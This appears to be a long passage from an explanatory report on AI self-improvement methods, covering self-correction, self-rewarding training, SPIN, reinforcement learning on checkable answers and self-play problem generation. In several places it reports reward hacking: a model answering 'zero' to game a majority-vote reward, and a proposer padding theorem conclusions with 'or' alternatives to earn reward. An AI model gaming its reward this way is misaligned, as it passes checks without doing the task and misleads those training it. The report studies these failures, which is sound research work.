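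In 2025 a method called TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) used the vote as a training signal, rewarding a model whenever its answer matched the majority answer. Maths scores rose substantially without an answer key. Shafayat and colleagues studied the same idea that year and found that it did about as well as training on correct answers at first, but that long runs collapsed. Because the reward measures agreement, a model can earn full reward by answering "zero" to every question, a form of reward hacking that the vote can't detect.

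Jie Huang and colleagues mainly tested asking a model to review its answer and try again. This involves no training, but it directly tests whether a model's judgement of its own work is useful. The last column gives the results when the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right.

| Model and test | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Reviews stopped by answer key |
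|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |

All the models did worse after reviewing their work. GPT-3.5 kept most of its GSM8K answers, but its changes spoiled right answers more often than they fixed wrong ones. The figures for the other models come from 200 questions per test, so a difference of two or three points means little. With the answer key, the models improved instead, because their right answers were protected from changes. On multiple-choice questions, they could also use the key to rule out an option. Earlier papers had reported successful self-correction with this kind of help.

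Another reported success came from a poor first prompt. Self-Refine had raised a model's score from 44% to 67% on the task of writing a text that included a list of given words. Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, and the model scored 82% before any self-correction. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75%.

The prediction held for the models of 2023, and the "Yet" in the paper's title was justified, because later models learned to check and revise as they work. They learned this largely through training on problems with checkable answers, so their skill at self-correction comes partly from outside checks.

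### Self-rewarding training

In the sudoku and maths experiments, the loop improved the answers but did nothing directly to improve the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) hoped the judge would improve too. If it did, the limit of 60 questions in the example above would rise with each round.

They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. Then they repeated these steps:

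1. A separate, fixed model wrote new requests.
2. The model being trained wrote four answers to each.
3. It graded each answer three times on a five-point scale and averaged the grades.
4. Training raised the probability of the best answer relative to the worst, a technique called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

The model went through two rounds of training on its own grades. People often describe this as three rounds of self-improvement, but the first model had learned only from the starting examples.

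| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The model improved as a judge, but by only three points in all. Its win rate doubled, but so did the length of its answers, and GPT-4, which decided the wins, is known to rate long answers more highly. In their own blind comparisons on 50 requests, the researchers also preferred the later models. The model didn't improve at maths, and the researchers concluded that the method mainly helped it make better use of its existing knowledge. They expected the effect to level off in realistic settings.

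Later work supports that expectation. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) tested a similar method on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The model's win rate, corrected for length, rose from 20.3% to 21.8% and then fell to 16.9% in the third round. The model had seen the same requests in every round, and the paper suggests that new ones might have helped. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a follow-up called Meta-Rewarding addressed the judge's slow progress by having the model grade its own judgments and train on those grades as well. However, the same model still writes the answers, judges them and grades the judgments, so a misconception shared by all three roles would remain.

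Without an outside check, there is also no way to determine when a loop should stop, because measuring the gap requires an answer key. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own standing instructions until they signalled that they were finished. Two Claude models stopped in every run. GPT-4o stopped in 11% of its runs, and in one extended run it was still adding material at version 101. The stopping point depended more on the model than on what it had been asked to optimise.

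### SPIN: self-play against a reference answer

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), Chen, Deng and colleagues presented their method, SPIN, as a relative of AlphaGo Zero. The model answers a set of questions that already have reference answers. The next version learns to prefer the reference answers to the previous version's, then writes the answers for the next round.

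A 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six standard tests rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the next 1.3, and the last two about 1.0 between them. The method's own mathematics predicts this slowdown. Under ideal conditions, one round changes the probability p of an answer to something proportional to

p × (p_ref / p)^(1/λ)

where p_ref is how often the answer occurs in the reference data and λ controls the size of the step. With λ = 2, each round removes half of the remaining difference, measured on a logarithmic scale. Once the model's answers match the reference answers, there is nothing left to tell apart and training stops. Chen and colleagues say that the fixed data "inherently imposes a ceiling". They call the data human, but OpenAI's models had written the dialogues, so the ceiling in this experiment was imitation of another language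 model.

The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is therefore misleading. In Go, the standard to beat rises as the program improves, whereas in SPIN it stays fixed. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that SPIN belongs to a known family of methods for imitating an expert, in which one player is trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and the learner is trained to make the two indistinguishable.

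Their results also suggest that the self-play added little. Averaged over four tests, Qwen3-4B scored 63.2 before training and 64.0, 64.4 and 64.8 after successive rounds of SPIN. Ordinary training on the same reference answers gave 64.9. A version of self-play that Li and colleagues designed to be more stable reached 66.7, so the details of the method matter. But its gains also shrank, from 0.7 points in the second round to 0.4 in the third.

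### Better judges

The strongest argument against a fixed limit is that judges keep improving. When Song and colleagues had models reason before scoring, the *relative* gap (the gain as a share of the possible improvement) grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model. Combining several ways of judging also widened the gap. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the separate methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all of them gave 3.7.

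But better models also make subtler mistakes. When the judge stayed the same, the gap shrank as the model writing the answers got stronger. A new generation of models is better at both judging and writing, so it doesn't necessarily have more to gain, in absolute terms, from judging its own answers.

Written criteria make a larger difference. On the misleading cases that Yu and colleagues assembled, the criteria helped other judges as well as DeepSeek-V3.2, raising accuracy from 54% to 75% for GPT-5.1 and from 50% to 84% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Judges are probably more accurate on ordinary cases, but reward hacking pushes self-training towards the cases that mislead the judge.

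Whether this counts against the prediction depends on who writes the criteria. If a person writes them, the loop has gained outside information, even if it is only a page long. The term "self-improvement" can hide this. Yang and colleagues, for example, define it to allow outside verifiers and teacher models, as long as no person has to step in while the loop runs. A reported gain on essays or medical questions may therefore depend heavily on a human-written rubric or a stronger judge. There is also less evidence about such tasks, since Yu and colleagues found that most self-play studies still use problems whose answers a program can check.

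Several models have improved by judging their own answers, so the strong claim that this is impossible was wrong. The weaker claim, that the gains run out without new information, has held so far. The gains usually run out within about three rounds, though that number has no special meaning because a round can contain any amount of training. A stronger model with a better judge can start and stop at a higher level, but the mistakes its judge makes consistently will remain.

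## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: does it go beyond the base model?

In mathematics and coding, a program can compare a model's final answer with a known one or run its code on test cases, so the model doesn't have to judge its own answers. Researchers call training on such feedback *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that pass the check more likely.

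Reinforcement learning on checkable answers supplies the missing check, but the loop can still reinforce only what the model already produces at least occasionally. It may therefore make a model more reliable without ever taking it beyond its *base model*, the version trained on text before any reinforcement learning.

### STaR and ReST-EM

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early version of the loop around GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

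1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem in a training set.
2. A program discards every attempt with a wrong answer.
3. Training starts again from the original GPT-J, using only the attempts that are left.
4. The new model attempts the problems, and the cycle repeats.

A problem that the model fails contributes nothing to step 3, so the model stops improving once it stops solving new problems. To address this, the researchers showed the model the right answer to each failed problem as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed.

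Hints worked well for addition. After one round with them, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model got 89.5% of sums with up to five digits right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, hints made little difference. Accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% in 36 rounds without them, and ten more rounds with them brought it to 10.7%. The model was still training on less than 30% of the problems, because it couldn't produce a right answer to the rest.

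ReST-EM, the method in *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), used larger models and gave them more attempts at each problem. Google's PaLM 2 models wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem and 64 to each programming problem. Most of the gain came in the first round. On competition maths, the largest model scored 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On programming problems, the model tracked in the paper got worse in the second round.

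Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were overfitting to a small set. The training set had 7,500 maths problems and only 2,342 programming problems, and the trouble was worse in programming. STaR had run out of problems it could solve, while ReST-EM probably had too few to begin with. Neither result implied that the loop would stall with a stronger model and more problems.

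### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran the loop on a much larger scale. Its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of human reasoning after its first training on text. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, an attempt earned a reward r of 1 if its answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The program then computed how much better or worse each attempt was than the others at the same problem:

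advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. R1-Zero therefore had the same weakness as STaR, but it started from a far more capable base model that solved more of its problems at least once.

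R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting raised it further to 86.7%. The model learned to write much longer answers in which it checked its steps and tried alternatives. Accuracy jumped when the developers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, so the old maximum had been limiting accuracy. They didn't use a neural network as the judge because they had found that such judges are prone to reward hacking in long runs.

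Khatri and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning took 100,000 hours of processor time, 3.75% of the computing used to train the base model. Such a large gain came from so little extra training that the base model may already have been able to do much of what the final model does.

### The ceiling argument

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested that suspicion with a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

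pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems.

In a hypothetical case, a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. After training, it always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% |
| 16 | 15% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 80% |
| 160 | 80% | 80% |
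| 256 | 92% | 80% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 80 times as many problems as the base model. Beyond about 160 attempts, the base model solves more, because training removed the base model's small chance of success on a fifth of the problems.

Yue and colleagues found such crossings in mathematics, programming and picture-based problems, for several families of small and medium-sized open models. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Nearly all the problems a trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model bounds the reasoning ability of current RLVR models.

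They also checked how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers. Those answers looked like ones the base model would often write itself. This fits the argument well, but the check covered only two AIME problems, so it is weak evidence that all the reasoning was already in the base model.

A model that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions did better than its base at every k. Such solutions contain steps that the student might never have tried, whereas RLVR uses only the student's own attempts. AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit by using search to find better moves than its network proposed, then training the network on them. RLVR has no equivalent step, since it only samples whole answers and keeps the right ones.

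### What a crossing can establish

If the base model overtakes the trained model at large k, training has left the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. It may still have learned to solve new ones, because a model that gains ten problems and loses thirty will also fall behind its base at large k.

The base model's pass@k is also not a strict ceiling, because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible text. With unlimited attempts, any base model would eventually solve every problem, so the comparison is meaningful only at a stated number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their numbers, typically 128 to 1,024, are practical.

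Even then, a base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct, so a student without an answer key would much rather have the trained model.

Yue and colleagues also left open whether more reinforcement learning could eventually make a model surpass its base. When they increased the attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, pass@k rose slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Their evidence was about the training methods of early 2025, which readers can easily forget when a title asks whether reinforcement learning "really" adds anything.

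### Longer training and the invisible leash

ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, was the most direct attempt to train past the supposed ceiling. Its developers suspected that earlier runs had been too short and covered too few kinds of task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 processor-hours and several techniques to keep its answers varied. According to a summary by Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies beyond its starting abilities.

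Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the ProRL models against their starting model problem by problem, mostly with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. For the second ProRL model, the count was:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both models solved it | 2,388 |
| Only the trained model solved it | 48 |
| Only the starting model solved it | 175 |
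| Neither solved it | 793 |

The trained model solved 48 problems that the base model did not, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. The term "invisible leash" refers to this pattern. Luck affects whether a model solves a problem that it gets right only once in thousands of attempts, but luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the difference.

Larger models lost much less. A 14-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-4 gained 16 problems and lost 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. But those models could already solve most of the test at the start, which left little room for gains.

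These counts also leave out most of what training achieved. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first ProRL model succeeded on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for its starting model. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so the puzzles are counted as showing no change.

ProRL also started from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, rather than from a true base model. DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the ability attributed to the starting model in the comparison may have come from that earlier reinforcement learning.

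### Lucky guesses

Pass@k can also overstate a base model's ability by counting right answers that come from bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average and score about 64% on pass@1,024.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

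They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts reason correctly. Correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and faulty reasoning 30% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.42. Attempts with correct reasoning earn 0.48 more than this on average, and those with faulty reasoning 0.12 less. Training favours correct reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, although it still rewards lucky guesses.

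Guessing can't account for all the crossings. Yue and colleagues checked for it by reading the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. The base model solved 25 of these and produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 of its 25. The researchers also found crossings in programming, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

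The new measure also has a weakness, because a smaller language model judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues confirmed the judge's reliability with manual checks, but at k = 1,024 even a rare error can change a problem's result. Their finding weakens the ceiling argument most for competition maths with short numerical answers, which many of the published comparisons use.

### Tests from 2026

Newer studies have looked at which problems a model can no longer solve after training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that these are problems the base model solves only rarely. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and makes 16 attempts, there is an 85% chance that all of them fail. Training may then settle on a wrong approach before the model has produced the right one. The paper proposes a way to protect these rare successes, but according to the paper, the method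 doesn't find solutions the base model lacks.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the model couldn't solve in 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable, but a growing number of other problems stopped being solvable as training went on. Updates from only the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updates from easier groups could lower it. This suggests that much of the narrowing comes from continuing to train on problems the model has already mastered, which a developer can avoid.

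A model can also reach new solutions by getting better at skills it already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long argument is the product of the chances of getting each step right. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so it would almost certainly fail in 256 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, the chance of finishing rises to 37%, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

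The two sides can therefore interpret the same numbers differently. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a small model called OLMo through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Yue and colleagues had treated a fall in pass@256 as evidence that training adds no new ability, but Bangera and Gupta interpreted the rise as evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

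They have a separate argument for that reading. They planted mistakes in worked problems and trained simple detectors to find them from the model's internal activity. The detectors did about equally well at every stage of training, so training hadn't noticeably improved how the model represented mistakes internally. That is a reasonable point about how the model changed, but the trained model could still solve more problems than the base model in the same number of attempts.

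Singh and colleagues had already found a similar rise, with ReST-EM improving pass@k at every k they tested. But Wu and colleagues found that, on a wider range of maths tests, an OLMo model of the same size started solving 83 problems and stopped solving 104.

Contrary to the strict prediction, trained models can solve some problems that their base models would miss in the same number of attempts. The milder finding, that models usually lose the ability to solve more problems than they gain through training, has held for most of the open models in these comparisons, with exceptions that depend on the training method and the test.

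### Where the compute curves flatten

Another way to look for a ceiling is to keep training and see where the score levels off. Khatri and colleagues did this with the S-shaped curve given at the start of the report, in which A is the ceiling. Besides the fix to the model's arithmetic, several changes moved the fitted A:

- Two newer formulas for updating the model raised it well above that of a popular older one.
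- Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.
- Larger batches of problems did the same, so a team that compared short runs would have picked the wrong batch size.
- A larger model had a much higher ceiling and beat the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so differences smaller than that mean little. The effects of the improvements also overlap. The arithmetic fix raised the ceiling by 0.09 in an early recipe but made hardly any difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place.

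Most teams never train long enough to see the curve flatten. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a straight line on a logarithmic scale,

score = R₀ + B × log(C / C_ref)

fits the earlier part of training about as well as the S-curve. Here C is the computing power spent, R₀ is the score at a reference amount C_ref, and B sets the slope. Both curves predicted maths scores reliably up to twice the computing power used for the fit, and were less dependable for coding and planning. A team with only that part of the curve can't tell whether its method is near a ceiling.

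The ceiling A also differs from the one Yue and colleagues proposed, because A limits the average success rate of single attempts, while theirs limits which problems a model can solve at least once in many attempts. In their experiments, the trained models' single-attempt accuracy was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A model could therefore improve enormously and then level off at A without reaching the limit supposedly set by its base model.

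### The mathematics of autumn 2026

All of these comparisons use problems with known answers. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved problems that nobody had solved before.

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and the next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

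On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the code, and it passed.

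These results refute the crudest form of the old objection, that a model can only repeat what people have already written, because no one had written these proofs. The ceiling argument is harder to test this way because it concerns what the base model would have produced in the same number of attempts. A proof that no one has written can still have a tiny, nonzero probability under the base model.

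Reinforcement learning was only one possible source of the success. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge, a mathematician, guided the search from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort used thousands of agents. A better base model could also have contributed to any of these results.

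With a proof checker, one success among thousands of attempts is enough, so this is where pass@k matters in practice and where losing rare solutions should hurt most. But small gains in the reliability of each step also matter most in long proofs. Even if training only made existing skills more reliable, it could still have let the model find long proofs that the base model would not have found in any practical number of attempts.

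Leading developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing for it in o3 as in the earlier o1 model. It would be useful to compare the models behind the 2026 results with their base versions on the same problems, but outside researchers can't do this. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions of their leading models, and OpenAI hadn't released the model behind the 722 manuscripts in any form when it posted them. It is therefore undecided whether reinforcement learning took these models beyond what their base versions could have found.

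## Language models that set their own problems

A model that trains on a fixed set of checkable problems gradually exhausts it. The model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, and fewer problems remain useful as it improves. The obvious remedy is to have a model write new ones. If one copy invents problems and another solves them, the supply never runs out, and the problems can get harder as the solver gets better.

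In backgammon or Go, a program that plays a copy of itself always has an opponent of about the right strength. A model that writes its own maths problems has no such guarantee, because a problem can be trivial, impossible or meaningless. The designers therefore have to decide which problems earn a reward for the *proposer*, the copy of the model that writes them.

### Rewarding the right difficulty

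Most methods reward the proposer according to how often the solver succeeds. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

where p is the share of the solver's answers that count as right. The reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use 1 − p, but give nothing for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, give the full reward for any p from 25% to 75%, and gradually less outside that range. If the solver attempts a problem eight times, the proposer earns:

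| Successes | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Tool-R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Absolute Zero rewards its proposer most for problems the solver can barely solve, while the other two favor problems it solves about half the time. The argument for one half is that training compares right attempts with wrong ones, and the variance of the results, p(1 − p), is largest when the solver's success rate p is one half. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that the solver's distance from an ideal solver is at least proportional to this variance. Because this is only a lower bound, it implies that the solver can learn from problems it solves half the time, but not that it learns the most from them.

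A more serious drawback is that p measures only how hard a problem is, and a problem can be hard for uninteresting reasons. Suppose the solver proves a lemma half the time, and the lemma would help it solve many other geometry problems. Suppose it also adds 30 five-digit numbers correctly half the time, because it tends to make a mistake somewhere. R-Zero's proposer earns the full reward for either problem, and the sum is much easier to write.

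If nothing outside the model supplies the answers, an answer can only count as right if it matches the solver's most common one. Asked how many squares are on a chessboard, a solver might answer 64 half the time and 204 the other half, depending on whether it counts the larger squares. The question would then earn the maximum reward because its ambiguity splits the answers evenly.

### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

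Absolute Zero avoids the ambiguity by using Python as an external check. One model both sets the tasks and solves them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the other two. For example, if the program sorts a list and drops the smallest item, the input [3, 1, 2] gives [2, 3]. Python runs the program to get the true output, and later checks the solver's answer.

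With this method, versions of a Qwen coding model with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The models practised only on code, but the 7-billion-parameter coding model also gained 15.2 points on maths tests. The trained models scored 1.8 points higher on average than earlier ones that had learned from tens of thousands of human-selected problems. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the base models had already learned from human text.

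R-Zero has no external check on its answers. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 maths questions and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label. A question stays in the training set if three to seven of the ten answers match the label. The solver then trains to agree with the labels.

Qwen3-4B's average score on seven maths tests started at 42.6, rose to 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 after the first three rounds, then fell to 46.5 after the fourth. More than four-fifths of the gain up to the peak came in the first round. Some of that gain didn't require a trained proposer, because questions from an untrained one raised the score to 45.0. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round.

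The labels also became less accurate as the questions got harder. In a check using GPT-4o, 79% were correct in the first round and 63% in the third. Huang and colleagues found that this couldn't fully explain the models' decline. In a separate check using Gemini, the smallest model had already begun to decline when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. They suspect that training only on self-generated text had caused a form of model collapse.

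The longer rerun of R-Zero by Wang and colleagues supports this. Between the peak at round 4 and the end at round 15, the share of problems the model could solve at least once in eight attempts fell from 75% to 56%. The number of different correct solutions it found per problem fell by nearly half.

Results also depend on whether the proposer and solver are separate models. When one model played both parts in R-Zero, its score peaked after the first round, and by round three only a third of its labels were right. Absolute Zero also uses a single model, but Python computes the answers, so the model's misconceptions can't corrupt them.

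However, an external check doesn't guarantee lasting progress. Wang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero and other self-training methods for 15 rounds on the 4-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell in every case.

### Tool-R0 and model size

Tool-R0 teaches models to call software tools, such as a flight-booking function. The proposer writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call. Automatic checks confirm that the tool is on the list, that the call includes the required details and that those details appear in the request. These checks can't confirm that the call does what the user wanted, so the solver also rates how well the call matches the request.

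After three rounds, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 24.9% to 47.8% on five tests, and a 3-billion-parameter model from 44.0% to 48.5%. When Acikgoz and colleagues continued to five rounds, the smaller models typically peaked around the third, while the 3-billion-parameter model kept improving with no sign of leveling off.

Larger models also kept improving for longer under R-Zero, so size seems to delay the plateau. Five rounds are too few to tell whether size does more than delay it. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model had also improved for three rounds before it got worse. The larger Tool-R0 model gained less than five points in its first three rounds, so it may just have been improving more slowly.

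### Theorem proving

Models that write their own problems have kept improving for much longer in formal mathematics, where a program such as Lean checks every proof. The usual method before 2025 was *expert iteration*, in which a model attempts a list of theorems, trains on the proofs that pass and tries again. This method proved at most 13.2% of LeanWorkbook, a large set of formal statements. By then, 98.5% of the computing went into attempts that produced no proof.

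*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) added a proposer, which takes a theorem the solver has already proved and a lemma from the proof, and writes a related conjecture. The proposer then trains on conjectures that meet three conditions: the solver proved them in at most a quarter of its attempts, the proof used the lemma, and the statement passed a filter for elegance. The last two conditions make it harder for the proposer to earn a reward with contrived problems.

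STP proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook after about 241 million attempted proofs and 3.6 million conjectures. The 13.2% came from another team's run, so a different starting model may account for part of the difference. But Dong and Ma also compared the two methods from the same checkpoints in another proof checker, Isabelle, and STP again proved more for the same number of attempts.

At one point in the Isabelle experiments, the model had made 2.5 million attempts at statements it hadn't yet proved, and 131 were correct. It could prove at least 47% of its own conjectures, so these gave it far more to learn from. Training continued for more than 50 rounds, though *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tended to cluster around certain topics even when the starting theorems were varied.

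DeepMind's AlphaProof generates problems for a narrower purpose, which is to help it solve a particular hard problem. It first learns from millions of problems that a program has translated into Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes how it then generates millions of variants of a very hard problem and trains on them before trying the original again. This loop only has to continue until the original problem is solved. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score.

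### A guide for the proposer

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, wanted to know why self-play with language models levels off, and ran it for much longer than most earlier studies had. They chose 3,323 Lean problems, after removing the easy ones and trying to remove any that were false. A problem counted as solved once the model had proved it at any point in the run. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, acted as solver, proposer and *guide*:

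1. For each target problem still unsolved, the proposer writes a simpler, related problem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide grades each new problem on how relevant it is to its target and how cleanly it is written.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems it solved no more than half the time. The proposer trains on a difficulty reward multiplied by the guide's grade.

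The difficulty reward is 1 − p, or zero if the solver never succeeded or the problem was among the easiest 30% of its batch. The guide's grade is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with relevance from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy 1 if the problem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. The grade can't go below zero, and it is automatically zero if complexity is 3 or 4.

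If the solver proves a new problem in two of its eight attempts, the difficulty reward is 0.75. If the problem also has a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions, its grade is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 and the proposer earns 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. An equally hard and relevant problem whose conclusion lists several unrelated alternatives earns nothing.

When Bailey and colleagues left the guide out, the proposer learned to write that sort of problem. More than 80% of its conclusions ended up as alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% among the target problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Proving "A or B or C" only requires proving one of the three, so adding alternatives is probably an easy way to make a statement confusing but still provable. The solver had more solvable problems to train on than before, yet it solved fewer of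 the targets. Bailey and colleagues argue that this reward hacking by the proposer is why earlier systems plateaued.

The baseline was the best of three ordinary reinforcement-learning methods tuned on the same problems. In fewer than 80 rounds, self-play with the guide passed the level at which the baseline's fitted curve flattens, and its own fitted curve flattens at a level 7% higher. After 200 rounds, it had solved more of the problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same model did with four attempts at each. The comparison favors the smaller model, which by then had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes.

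Progress was slow by the end. After 8 million attempts, the guided system had solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 problems that the baseline had failed to solve in 4 million, and the number was still growing steadily. But the S-shaped curve that Bailey and colleagues fitted to the whole run levels off at 67.1%, which would leave a third of the problems unsolved however long training continued. Some of those may be false statements that got through the filter, which no method could prove.

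The guide accounts for a small part of the improvement. Without it, the fitted ceiling was 65.5%, and the fits are uncertain by about 1.1 points. Showing the proposer the unsolved problems helped more. A proposer with neither the unsolved problems nor the guide did no better than the baseline, which had no proposer.

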